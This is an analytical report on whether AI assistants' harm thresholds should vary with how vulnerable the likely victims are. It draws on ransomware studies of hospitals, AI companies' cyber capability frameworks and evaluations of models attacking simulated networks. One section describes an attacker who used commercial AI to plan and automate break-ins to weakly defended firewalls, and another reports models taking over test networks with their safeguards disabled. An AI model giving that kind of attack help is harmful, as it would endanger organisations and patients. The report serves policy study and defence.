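# Should AI Harm Thresholds Depend on How Vulnerable the Likely Victims Are?

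## What is a harm threshold, and what makes a victim vulnerable?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer most requests and refuse some. Many refusals are meant to prevent harm to other people, since someone could use the answer to break into a computer or defraud a pensioner. Many useful answers carry a little of that risk, so developers must decide how much is too much. A harm threshold is the level of risk above which the assistant refuses or the developer adds safeguards to the model. The open question is whether that level should depend on who the victim would be.

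Suppose two users each ask an assistant for a script that tries a list of common passwords against a staff login page and reports which accounts open. Their messages are identical except that one names a large international bank and the other a rural hospital with a part-time IT manager. This is a dual-use request, meaning the same answer can help both defenders and attackers. Security staff run such tests on their own systems to find weak passwords, and criminals run them to break in. Should the two users get different answers?

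One reply is that requests for the same action deserve the same treatment. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the user's stated purpose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their preambles. Both asked the model to use a set of cloud credentials, download every file whose name suggested a password or key, and then clear the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. The researchers consider this a fault because a malicious user can write whatever preamble works.

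The name of the target is a different sort of detail because it helps show what would happen if the attempt succeeded. Linder and colleagues allow for this. For example, they rate a request to delay a hospital's switch to emergency power as very high risk because people could die. The same delay at a furniture warehouse would be a nuisance.

### Thresholds for requests and thresholds for models

A refusal threshold is a harm threshold that an assistant applies to a single request. A capability threshold is one that a developer applies to a whole model, based on what the model can do. Most published rules concern capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. According to its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a model typically crosses the threshold in members' cyberattack policies if it can either significantly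 help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or run an attack from start to finish without a human.

Neither ability is a measure of risk in the ordinary sense. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and point to industries that set limits in those terms. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think such limits are more principled, but advise AI companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough.

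A developer sets a capability threshold before release, when there is no particular victim to consider, whereas a later request sometimes names a victim. So the bank and hospital cases mainly concern refusal thresholds. Vulnerability still matters somewhat for capability thresholds, because the developer has to choose which targets to test the model against. A model that fails against a hardened target, meaning an organisation with up-to-date software, strong authentication and active defenders, could succeed against a weakly defended one, which lacks those things, often because it is short of money or staff.

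According to Linder and colleagues, developers currently write a policy and then train models to refuse or flag requests in line with it. Observers therefore mostly infer a model's refusal threshold from its behaviour. The numbers below are only a way to check whether a policy makes sense, and an assistant doesn't need to work out a dollar figure before it answers.

In this field, "vulnerable" usually refers to users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lists the vulnerability of "those involved" among the things that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves. Its example is that Claude should take more care in consumer products, where the user may be vulnerable. This report is instead about vulnerable downstream victims. A downstream victim is a person or organisation, other than the user, who could suffer from what the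 user does with the AI's help.

A user can explain, object, or accept a risk to themselves, and Anthropic treats such consent as relevant. The rural hospital is not part of the conversation and probably doesn't know about it. The hospital may have hired the user to run the test, and so consented to it, but the assistant cannot see the contract that would show this.

### The three parts of vulnerability

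UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives the standard definition used by disaster specialists, which is susceptibility to the impacts of hazards. The agency defines people's capacity to cope separately. For deciding what an AI assistant should help with, it is useful to broaden the definition and consider its parts separately: how easily the victim comes to harm, how much is lost, including by people who depend on the victim, and how hard it is to recover.

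An organisation can be vulnerable in some of these ways but not others. Suppose the rural hospital is easy to break into because it runs old software and has nobody watching its network at night. The repair bill would be small next to a bank's, but the patients could lose a great deal because the nearest other emergency department is an hour's drive away. Suppose also that the IT manager copies the records every evening to a disk in a locked cupboard, and the staff still know how to work on paper, so the hospital is back to normal in two days. It scores badly on ease of harm and size of loss, but rather well on recovery.

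A single label such as "high" or "low" vulnerability would hide important differences between organisations. The bank might be very hard to enter and have an enormous amount to lose, but recover fast because it has spare systems and a large insurance policy. A food charity could be as easy to enter as the hospital and lose only $20,000, yet might never reopen because it has no reserves.

Safety regulators also sometimes group people who are easily injured with people who can't easily escape. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises planning authorities on what to allow near sites that store dangerous substances, and it sorts proposed developments into four levels of sensitivity. Hospitals and prisons both start at level 3. Hospital patients may be especially prone to injury, and evacuating them may be very difficult. For prisons, HSE cites only the difficulty of emergency action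 and evacuation, since a healthy prisoner is no frailer than an office worker but isn't free to leave. Merging the two reasons into one level matters little for planning advice, which ends in a yes or a no. It would matter more in an argument about why hospitals deserve special treatment, which would need to specify which reason justifies it.

Linder and colleagues include reversibility when they grade the risk of an action, and in their scheme a medium risk is one where recovery takes months. But recovery time also depends on the victim, which is easy to overlook. An organisation with good backups can restore a deleted database in an afternoon, but the same loss can put an organisation without backups out of business.

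Being a hospital or a charity is therefore only a rough sign of vulnerability. A charity with excellent defences and enough savings to run for a year is not vulnerable merely because it is a charity, and many profitable small firms are vulnerable.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For a single request it has three factors:

expected harm = chance the user is malicious × uplift × loss if the attempt succeeds

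Uplift is how much the assistant's help raises the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. If an attacker would get in 20 times out of 100 alone and 25 times out of 100 with the assistant's help, the uplift is 0.05. Linder and colleagues similarly divide the danger of a response into the rise in the attacker's chance of success and the harm if the attack succeeds. They leave out the user's intention because, they argue, nobody can reliably infer it from a request.

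An assistant can still roughly estimate how often a kind of request comes from malicious people, even if it can't tell from a single request. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, since its decisions work more like policies than individual choices. The chance that the user is malicious is then the share of the 1,000 who mean harm. Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them, while others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. Both remarks fit the formula, which multiplies the share of malicious users by the loss, so the expected harm can be large when very few users are malicious and small when most of them are.

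Here are the bank and the hospital with numbers. Every figure is invented. The last row repeats the bank with a larger loss.

| Request names | Chance user is malicious | Uplift | Loss if attempt succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 0.01 | 0.001 | $50 million | $500 |
| Rural hospital | 0.01 | 0.05 | $5 million | $2,500 |
| Large bank, larger loss | 0.01 | 0.001 | $500 million | $5,000 |

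In the first two rows, the bank stands to lose ten times as much as the hospital, but the script is fifty times as useful against the hospital, so the expected harm is five times as high there. An assistant with a single refusal threshold of $1,000 in expected harm helps the user who named the bank and refuses the user who named the hospital. Answering 1,000 such messages, ten of them malicious, would cause an expected $500,000 of harm in the bank's case and $2.5 million in the hospital's.

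The last row shows that weak defences alone do not determine which victim calls for more caution. If a break-in at the bank would cost $500 million, perhaps because other firms depend on its payments, the expected harm is $5,000, twice the hospital's. The assistant should then refuse both requests, and if it could refuse only one, it should refuse the one targeting the bank. The two expected harms are equal when the bank's loss is $250 million.

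In principle, the $1,000 reflects the good that an answer does. Koessler and colleagues bring in benefits when somebody chooses what level of risk to accept, and Linder and colleagues estimate them from how much a request could improve security and how often legitimate users make it. The example assumes that a password test is worth the same to an honest tester at the bank as to one at the hospital. That may well be false, and if it is, there is a case for different thresholds that doesn't depend on how vulnerable either institution is to attack.

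It also assumes that the same share of users is malicious in both cases. If only two in 1,000 of the people asking about the hospital meant harm, the expected harm from those requests would fall to $500, the same as for the bank.

The middle factor, uplift, is different from how easy the victim is to harm. If the hospital's passwords are so bad that an attacker gets in 99 times out of 100 without help, the script can add at most one percentage point. The expected harm then drops to $500 or less, even though this hospital is far easier to harm than the one in the table. An assistant's help makes little difference when the attacker would fail even with it or succeed without it. It matters most for victims whose defences would stop an unaided attacker but not an aided one.

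*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The paper distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. The formula for a single request includes only efficacy uplift. If the script works unchanged on twenty similar hospitals and a malicious user tries them all, the $2,500 estimate becomes $50,000. Small organisations that all run the same cheap software may be exposed in the same way, and an estimate based on one named victim will leave out the harm to the others.

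Murray and colleagues also show how uncertain such numbers are. For one of the nine models, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, let them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied far more for quantities such as damage than for probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparison between the bank and the hospital has the same problem, because their ranking in the table depends on the size of the bank's loss, and the experts disagreed most about that kind of number.

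### A different estimate or a different threshold

In the first two rows of the table, the assistant treated the bank and the hospital differently because the estimates of expected harm differed. The threshold was $1,000 throughout, and nobody had to decide that hospitals matter more than banks. Anyone who accepts a fixed threshold must therefore accept different answers for different victims whenever the facts about them differ enough.

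If the losses stay at $50 million for the bank and $5 million for the hospital, but the uplift is 0.0016 for the bank and 0.016 for the hospital, both requests have an expected harm of $800. Under the fixed threshold, the assistant helps with both. For it to refuse only the hospital request, either the hospital's losses must get extra weight or its threshold must be lower. With a weight of 1.5, the hospital's $800 counts as $1,200, which is over the threshold, while the bank's $800 still counts as $800. Lowering the hospital's threshold to about $667 has the same effect. Either way, the assistant gives different answers to requests with equal expected harm.

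That step needs a moral argument about how much a given loss should count depending on who bears it. Someone who wants more caution about hospitals because they run old software, or because patients suffer when the systems go down, can make the case with evidence about software and patients, and all of that evidence belongs in the estimate. Once the estimates are $800 each, more evidence of this kind can't support the step. The best-known moral claim that could is priority weighting, which counts a loss for more when it falls on someone worse off.

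Existing safety rules often blur the threshold with the estimate of harm. HSE draws three zones around a hazardous site. In the middle zone, it advises against building a hospital but not against an ordinary development of up to 30 homes. Its stated reasons for what looks like a lower threshold for hospitals are mostly about the estimate. The zone reflects the danger at a location, and patients there are more likely to come to harm than householders. For the largest hospitals, HSE adds that society has more reason to worry even where no single patient runs much risk, which seems more like a judgement about how much weight a large accident deserves.

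American rules for gas plants are harder to classify, because they start from a person's yearly risk of death. NFPA 59A, a national fire-safety standard for liquefied natural gas plants, keeps schools, hospitals and similar places out of any area where that risk exceeds about 3 in 10 million. For ordinary places the limit is 5 in 100,000, more than a hundred times higher. Both limits concern the same harm, so the threshold itself seems to vary with vulnerability, and Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas rules of this kind to show how principles other than overall welfare can shape a limit. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), written by engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, gives a more practical explanation, which is that regulators treat vulnerable groups differently at least in part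 because these groups cannot quickly escape a developing leak. If the risk figure for a location leaves out how fast its occupants can leave, a lower limit for hospitals partly corrects for that omission.

The engineers were proposing limits for gas trains, and a derailment happens so fast that evacuation does less good for anyone. So they recommended that regulators automatically accept only the stricter level of risk, for everybody. This narrowed the gap between hospitals and other places, because the factual reason for it had weakened. But regulators could still approve a higher risk for ordinary places after case-by-case review, which they could not do for hospitals, schools or prisons.

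The same test applies to a rule that tells an assistant to take extra care over hospitals. If the rule exists because attacks on hospitals tend to do more damage than a hurried estimate would suggest, it should not apply to a hospital with first-rate defences and good backups. If people would keep the rule even for that hospital, where the expected harm is no higher than a bank's, they are applying a weight. People who do both without noticing can count the same harm twice. Suppose the $5 million loss already includes the harm to patients, and somebody then adds the weight of 1.5 because patients depend on the hospital. In the $800 case, that mistake is enough to make the assistant refuse instead of help.

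## How much worse is the harm when the victim is weakly defended?

The losses in the bank and hospital example were invented. Data from real attacks can replace some of them, though imperfectly. In the ideal study, researchers would launch the same attack on many organisations that differ only in their defences, then add up the damage. That would be unethical, so they study attacks by criminals instead, and most of their results concern one part of vulnerability at a time.

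### Getting in

The clearest case of an attacker using AI against weak defences comes from early 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, someone got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's investigators think the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably after money.

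A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The owners of these firewalls had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code from a phone. The attacker used automated scripts to look for these pages and try common passwords, and so did not need a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker then copied the firewalls' settings, which contain more passwords, and used them to get into the networks behind the firewalls.

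The attacker used commercial AI services at every stage. They used at least two to write tools and plan attacks, and once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's internal network and asked how to get into the machines they hadn't yet reached. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

The attacker did badly against decent defences. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against organisations that had updated their software or closed unneeded connections, and they describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The AI's plans were technically accurate, but when something unexpected came up, the attacker could not adapt them and usually moved on to a more weakly defended target.

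So weak defences largely determined who suffered in this campaign. AI's contribution is harder to judge, because AWS does not report how many firewalls the attacker tried and failed to breach, or estimate how many the same person would have breached without AI. Criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before chatbots, so some of the 600 owners might have been victims anyway. The case also involves a single attacker, whom Amazon could study in detail only because they had left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

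The victims were not necessarily small or poor. The attacker scanned for exposed login pages and targeted whatever the scans found, and AWS saw signs that some of the firewalls belonged to large organisations or to companies that run networks for other firms. Good defences may also become less of an advantage. They helped a lot here because the attacker was unskilled and the AI did not make up for that, but a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself would let unskilled attackers do so too.

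### What patients lose when a hospital loses its computers

The best evidence on the size of the loss comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Hospitals are a common target, and patients often suffer in mundane ways. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer check which instruments were sterile. Elsewhere, staff reported on social media that they had lost track of patients when the bed monitoring system failed.

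Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) estimated how many patients die as a result of these attacks in *Hacked to Pieces?*. They linked a database of attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2021 to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They studied patients who were already in one of 148 hospitals when an attack began. Neither the patients nor their doctors could have known the attack was coming, so it could not have influenced which patients were in the hospital.

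People who stay in hospital longer tend to be sicker, so these patients are not directly comparable with those who left shortly before the attack. Neprash and colleagues therefore measured the same gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not attacked, and subtracted it. The remaining rise in the chance of dying in hospital was 1.27 percentage points, on an average of about 3.7%. This is an increase of about a third, or roughly one more death for every 80 patients. When they instead used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.40 points.

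It is clearer that there is an effect than how large it is. The standard error of the first estimate implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate to 1.15 points, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. An earlier draft, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, found a rise of only 0.77 points, which was marginally significant. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving.

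The average also hides differences between attacks and between patients. For 31 severe attacks, in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the draft's estimate of the rise was 1.3 to 1.9 points. For Black patients across all the attacks, it was about 2.2 points. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that underserved patients suffer most when a hospital is under strain. If that is right, how vulnerable patients are to an attack also depends on factors unrelated to the hospital's computers.

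An attack on a hospital also affects patients elsewhere. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments in a different health system. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The typical wait for a treatment room rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left before seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients got their scans and treatment about as quickly as before.

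A before-and-after study of one city cannot rule out other causes, such as a seasonal rise in illness. Daily visits rose from 218 before the attack to 251 during it, but were still at 239 in the four weeks after the attacked hospitals had recovered, so ransomware may not have caused all of the increase. Ambulance arrivals are better evidence because they returned almost to their earlier level afterward.

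Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, 4 out of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, compared with 1 out of 22 during it and 5 out of 12 afterwards. The drop is alarming, but different outcomes for a few patients would change it a lot, and the researchers lacked full data on ambulance times and on whether a bystander had started resuscitation.

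Neprash and colleagues studied far more patients and found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Both results could be correct, because they counted patients who had already been admitted, while someone who collapses at home depends much more on how quickly an ambulance arrives and whether the emergency department has room.

None of these studies compares weakly defended hospitals with well-defended ones. They cover only successful attacks, so they help to estimate the harm a successful attack does, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. *Hacked to Pieces?* does help to explain why one successful attack can do more harm than another. In the draft, the total number of emergency visits in an area hardly changed during an attack, which means that other hospitals took in nearly all the patients, and that is possible only where other hospitals are within reach.

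*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) compares rural and urban hospitals. In the first week of an attack, inpatient admissions fell by 15% at rural hospitals and 17% at urban ones. Outpatient visits fell further at rural hospitals, and emergency visits fell further at urban ones. The overall disruption was similar, but the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times as far away for rural patients. The study measured visits and revenue, not deaths, but it is reasonable to infer from the distances that rural patients were in greater danger. That added danger has little to do with how good the hospital's cybersecurity was.

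### Money and recovery

The length of the disruption matters too. In San Diego it lasted four weeks. In 2017, ransomware called WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, but a fix stopped it within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, and it detected no rise in deaths.

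In the firewall case, the attacker specifically tried to get into the servers that held victims' backups. AWS points out that this would let an attacker destroy a victim's means of recovery before locking its files. A copy kept off the network, like the rural hospital's disk in a locked cupboard, would survive such an attack.

Patient numbers at American hospitals usually recover quickly after an attack. Neprash and colleagues found that they fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In their draft, they estimate the lost revenue at about $1.5 million for an average hospital, or 0.66% of annual revenue. Most hospitals keep only a few cents of each dollar as profit, and for a hospital with a 2% margin, that loss equals a third of the year's profit. The estimate excludes legal fees and the cost of investigating the attack.

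We don't yet know whether poorer hospitals recover more slowly from ransomware attacks. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash's team has just received $2.4 million for the first study of the long-term effects on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who can't pay. Until the team publishes its results, the claim that an attack could push such a hospital into cutting services is plausible but untested.

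For small firms and charities, the best regular figures are British. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the latest official survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with interviews from August to December 2025. Small organisations are clearly less prepared. Only 43% of micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, require a second check at login, and only 21% have a formal plan for responding to an attack. Charities look similar, at 38% and 19%. Larger businesses are much more likely to have a plan, but they also report more attacks:

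| UK businesses | Have a formal response plan | Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | Were victims of cyber crime in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 21% | 42% | 17% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 57% | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 76% | 69% | 48% |

When DSIT asked what the most disruptive of these incidents had cost, the median answer was £0 for both businesses and charities. The costliest 5% of cases started at £4,000 for micro and small businesses, £10,000 for medium and large ones, and £1,000 for charities. The threshold for the larger firms is only two and a half times as high, but a firm with 100 employees has 20 times the staff of a firm with five, so a bad case is probably harder for the small firm to afford.

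The survey can't show whether attacks rarely threaten a small organisation's survival, because organisations that have closed don't answer surveys and those without monitoring may never notice an intrusion. DSIT also warns that its headline figures don't fully reflect the rare and very expensive cases.

Harm also varies between individuals, and older people lose more to fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers crimes that Americans reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts total losses at $20.9 billion and the average loss at $20,699. People aged 60 and over lost $38,500 on average and $7.75 billion in all, about 37% of the total, according to HousingWire, a trade publication. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) puts the combined losses of people in their 30s and 40s at $4.6 billion. Some of the gap must reflect wealth, since a thief can take more from someone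 with a lifetime's savings, so it doesn't prove that older people are easier to deceive. But they also have less time to earn the money back. AI does not seem to have changed the pattern much so far. People aged 60 and over bore $352 million of the $893 million lost to scams that the FBI linked to AI, or 39%, close to their share of all losses.

### Who gets attacked, and who pays

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compared 163 American hospitals that were attacked between 2016 and 2021 with 4,368 that were not. Only 26% of the attacked hospitals were rural, compared with 49% of the others. The attacked hospitals also had higher average revenues ($361 million, against $222 million) and were more likely to be profitable. The two groups had similarly advanced electronic records. This suggests that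 criminals do not simply look for the weakest hospital, since rural hospitals would then be their usual victims.

One explanation is that criminals prefer victims who can pay. Another is that large hospitals have more staff to trick and more machines to break into. McGlave and colleagues had no data on failed attacks, so they could not tell whether a hospital escaped because it had good defences or because nobody attacked it. Their measure of technology also covered patient records, not security, so a hospital that rated highly could still have weak passwords. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that weakly defended hospitals are always the more likely victims. The British figures are consistent with this, though large firms may just be better at noticing attacks.

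For an AI assistant, this affects how likely the user is to be malicious. If people who want to extort money mostly ask about rich organisations, a request that names a small rural hospital is less suspicious than one that names a large urban hospital, so its expected harm is lower than the rural hospital's defences alone would suggest. However, AI may weaken the preference for rich victims, because an attacker who can try thousands of organisations with little effort, as in the firewall case, has less reason to skip the small ones.

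A second complication is that a few cases account for much of the damage. In *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the previous edition of the British survey, charities' most disruptive breach cost £3,240 on average. In the new edition, 95% of such breaches at charities cost no more than about £1,000. The two figures are from different years, but they suggest that a few very large losses pull up the average. Fraud losses are also uneven. HousingWire reports that more than 12,400 of the 201,266 older Americans who complained to the FBI lost over $100,000 each. This group, about 6% of the complainants, must have lost at least $1.24 billion, or 16% of the total.

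Expected harm depends on the average loss, so rare disasters add a lot to it even though most victims never experience one. Some of the worst happen at large organisations that many others depend on.

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest companies in the United States, passes bills and payments between insurers and a large part of the country's hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to get in through a remote login page that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they locked the company's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers to contain the attack and paid a $22 million ransom, but much of Change's payment system was down for weeks.

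UnitedHealth estimated its own costs at about $3.1 billion for 2024, under 1% of its revenue of roughly $400 billion, and it stayed very profitable. Many of its customers had a harder time. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 94% reported financial damage while 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. In an informal survey by the American Medical Association, 80% of doctors' practices said they had lost revenue from unpaid claims, and 55% said that owners had used personal money to cover expenses. Practices in serious trouble were probably more likely to respond, so those percentages may overstate the harm to practices in general. UnitedHealth lent providers several billion dollars without interest, which a poorer company could not have done.

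So a small clinic could have perfect passwords and still be unable to pay its nurses because of a weak login page at a company it didn't control. Anyone who judged the attack by the target's wealth would have missed most of the vulnerable victims. Change also doesn't fit neatly into either category of target. It could afford good defences and presumably had them in many places, but the attackers needed only one weak point.

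A large enough difference in losses can offset a difference in defences. In the earlier table, the script was fifty times as useful against the hospital as against the bank. An attack costs an average hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, and the attack on Change cost UnitedHealth about 2,000 times that, not counting the harm to patients or other businesses in either case. Change was an extreme case, so we can't assume that every break-in at such a company would end that way. But suppose only one successful break-in in 40 did, and the other 39 cost nothing. The average loss would still be about $78 million, roughly fifty times the hospital's. That would offset a script's fifty-fold greater usefulness against the hospital, so the two requests would have about the same expected harm.

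Weak defences are therefore a good guide to harm when the organisations do similar work on a similar scale and the likely attacker has modest skills. If only one of two rural hospitals of the same size has a second check at login, an assistant's help will usually do more damage at the other, unless its passwords are so poor that the attacker needs no help. If both hospitals are equally easy to enter, an attack is probably more harmful at the one farther from the next emergency department. The number of people who depend on each organisation matters much more than its defences when one is a village clinic and the other handles payments for thousands of clinics.

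## How do AI companies' rules treat the identity of the victim?

AI companies write one set of rules about what their models can do and another about what people may do with them, and the victim's identity matters differently in each. To decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards, several companies ask how well it performs against strong defences, which a rural hospital or a food charity often lacks. Their rules for users protect every organisation and name a few kinds of target.

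### Which targets count when a company assesses a model

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' capability thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026, and the table below summarizes them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in.

| Company and level | The model crosses the threshold if it can | Must the target be well defended? |
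|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws | On one of two routes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Yes |
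| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best practice, or find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | No |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No |
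| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their use | No |
| Microsoft, High | Help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new attacks on hardened targets | On one of two routes |

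Companies revise these documents often. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since January. The latest, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. The rows for those two companies therefore show their positions in January, which may have changed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the same cyber threshold, and OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in August.

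Three of the six companies mention well-defended targets. The Forum lists this emphasis as a main feature of current thresholds but adds that the companies disagree on what counts as good security. A model can usually meet the threshold in another way too. Microsoft also has a Medium level, not shown in the table, for help with simple phishing and impersonation, the attacks small organisations know best. OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest about defences, since both ways of reaching it involve hardened systems.

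Google's wording is the most favourable to small victims, at least on paper, because it doesn't mention the target and allows expected harm to add up across many victims. But the total must still be "severe", which Google doesn't quantify. Google also has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which would suit a wave of attacks on small organisations. So far it uses that tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risks of AI research and misaligned models, but not for cyberattacks.

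### The case for looking at strong defences

A model adds little when it breaks into a target that criminals could already enter without it. OpenAI applies this idea in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", meaning that they could not have been caused on that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021. Google likewise counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, and Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide. A model's success against very weak defences is therefore little evidence of uplift, the added harm or help that all three companies look for.

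These frameworks are also meant to prevent disasters. OpenAI calls a harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Evaluators would learn little about whether a model could do that by testing it against a dental practice's systems.

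A threshold that a company tests on well-defended targets can still protect weaker ones. When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before release, and nothing limits those safeguards to requests about well-defended organisations. If models became dangerous to banks and village clinics at about the same time, the company's choice of test target would hardly matter.

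The Change Healthcare attack is a counterexample to the argument from disasters, because a single login page without multi-factor authentication led to billions of dollars of damage. A model that can only find such pages could therefore contribute to a very large loss. The argument from uplift holds only for targets that anyone could break into, and many weakly defended networks would still stop a beginner without AI.

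### In 2026 the weakly defended network fell first

The best evidence on timing comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body that tests models on simulated company networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

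The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks. The test network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

The institute then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

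There are several reasons not to read this as a forecast of attacks on real banks. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The first and second networks also differ in more than the strength of their defences, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the defences.

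Even so, the events came in the expected order, and the delay was long enough to matter. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The institute's result on the hardened network came almost four months after that. The true gap could be shorter, because the institute has tried only three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, and another company's model might have beaten it sooner.

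If a company's only cyber threshold had been success against a hardened network, then during those months it could have released a model able to take over a small clinic's network unaided, and its framework would not have required any added safeguards. The clinic would have depended on the model's ordinary refusals for protection.

OpenAI did better than that, because High comes before Critical. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the model required safeguards even though it had failed against Zero Energy. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. On one set of hacking exercises, scores had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. A company that acts this early will protect weakly defended victims even if the official threshold mentions only stronger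 ones, but those victims are then relying on the company's caution rather than the wording of the rule.

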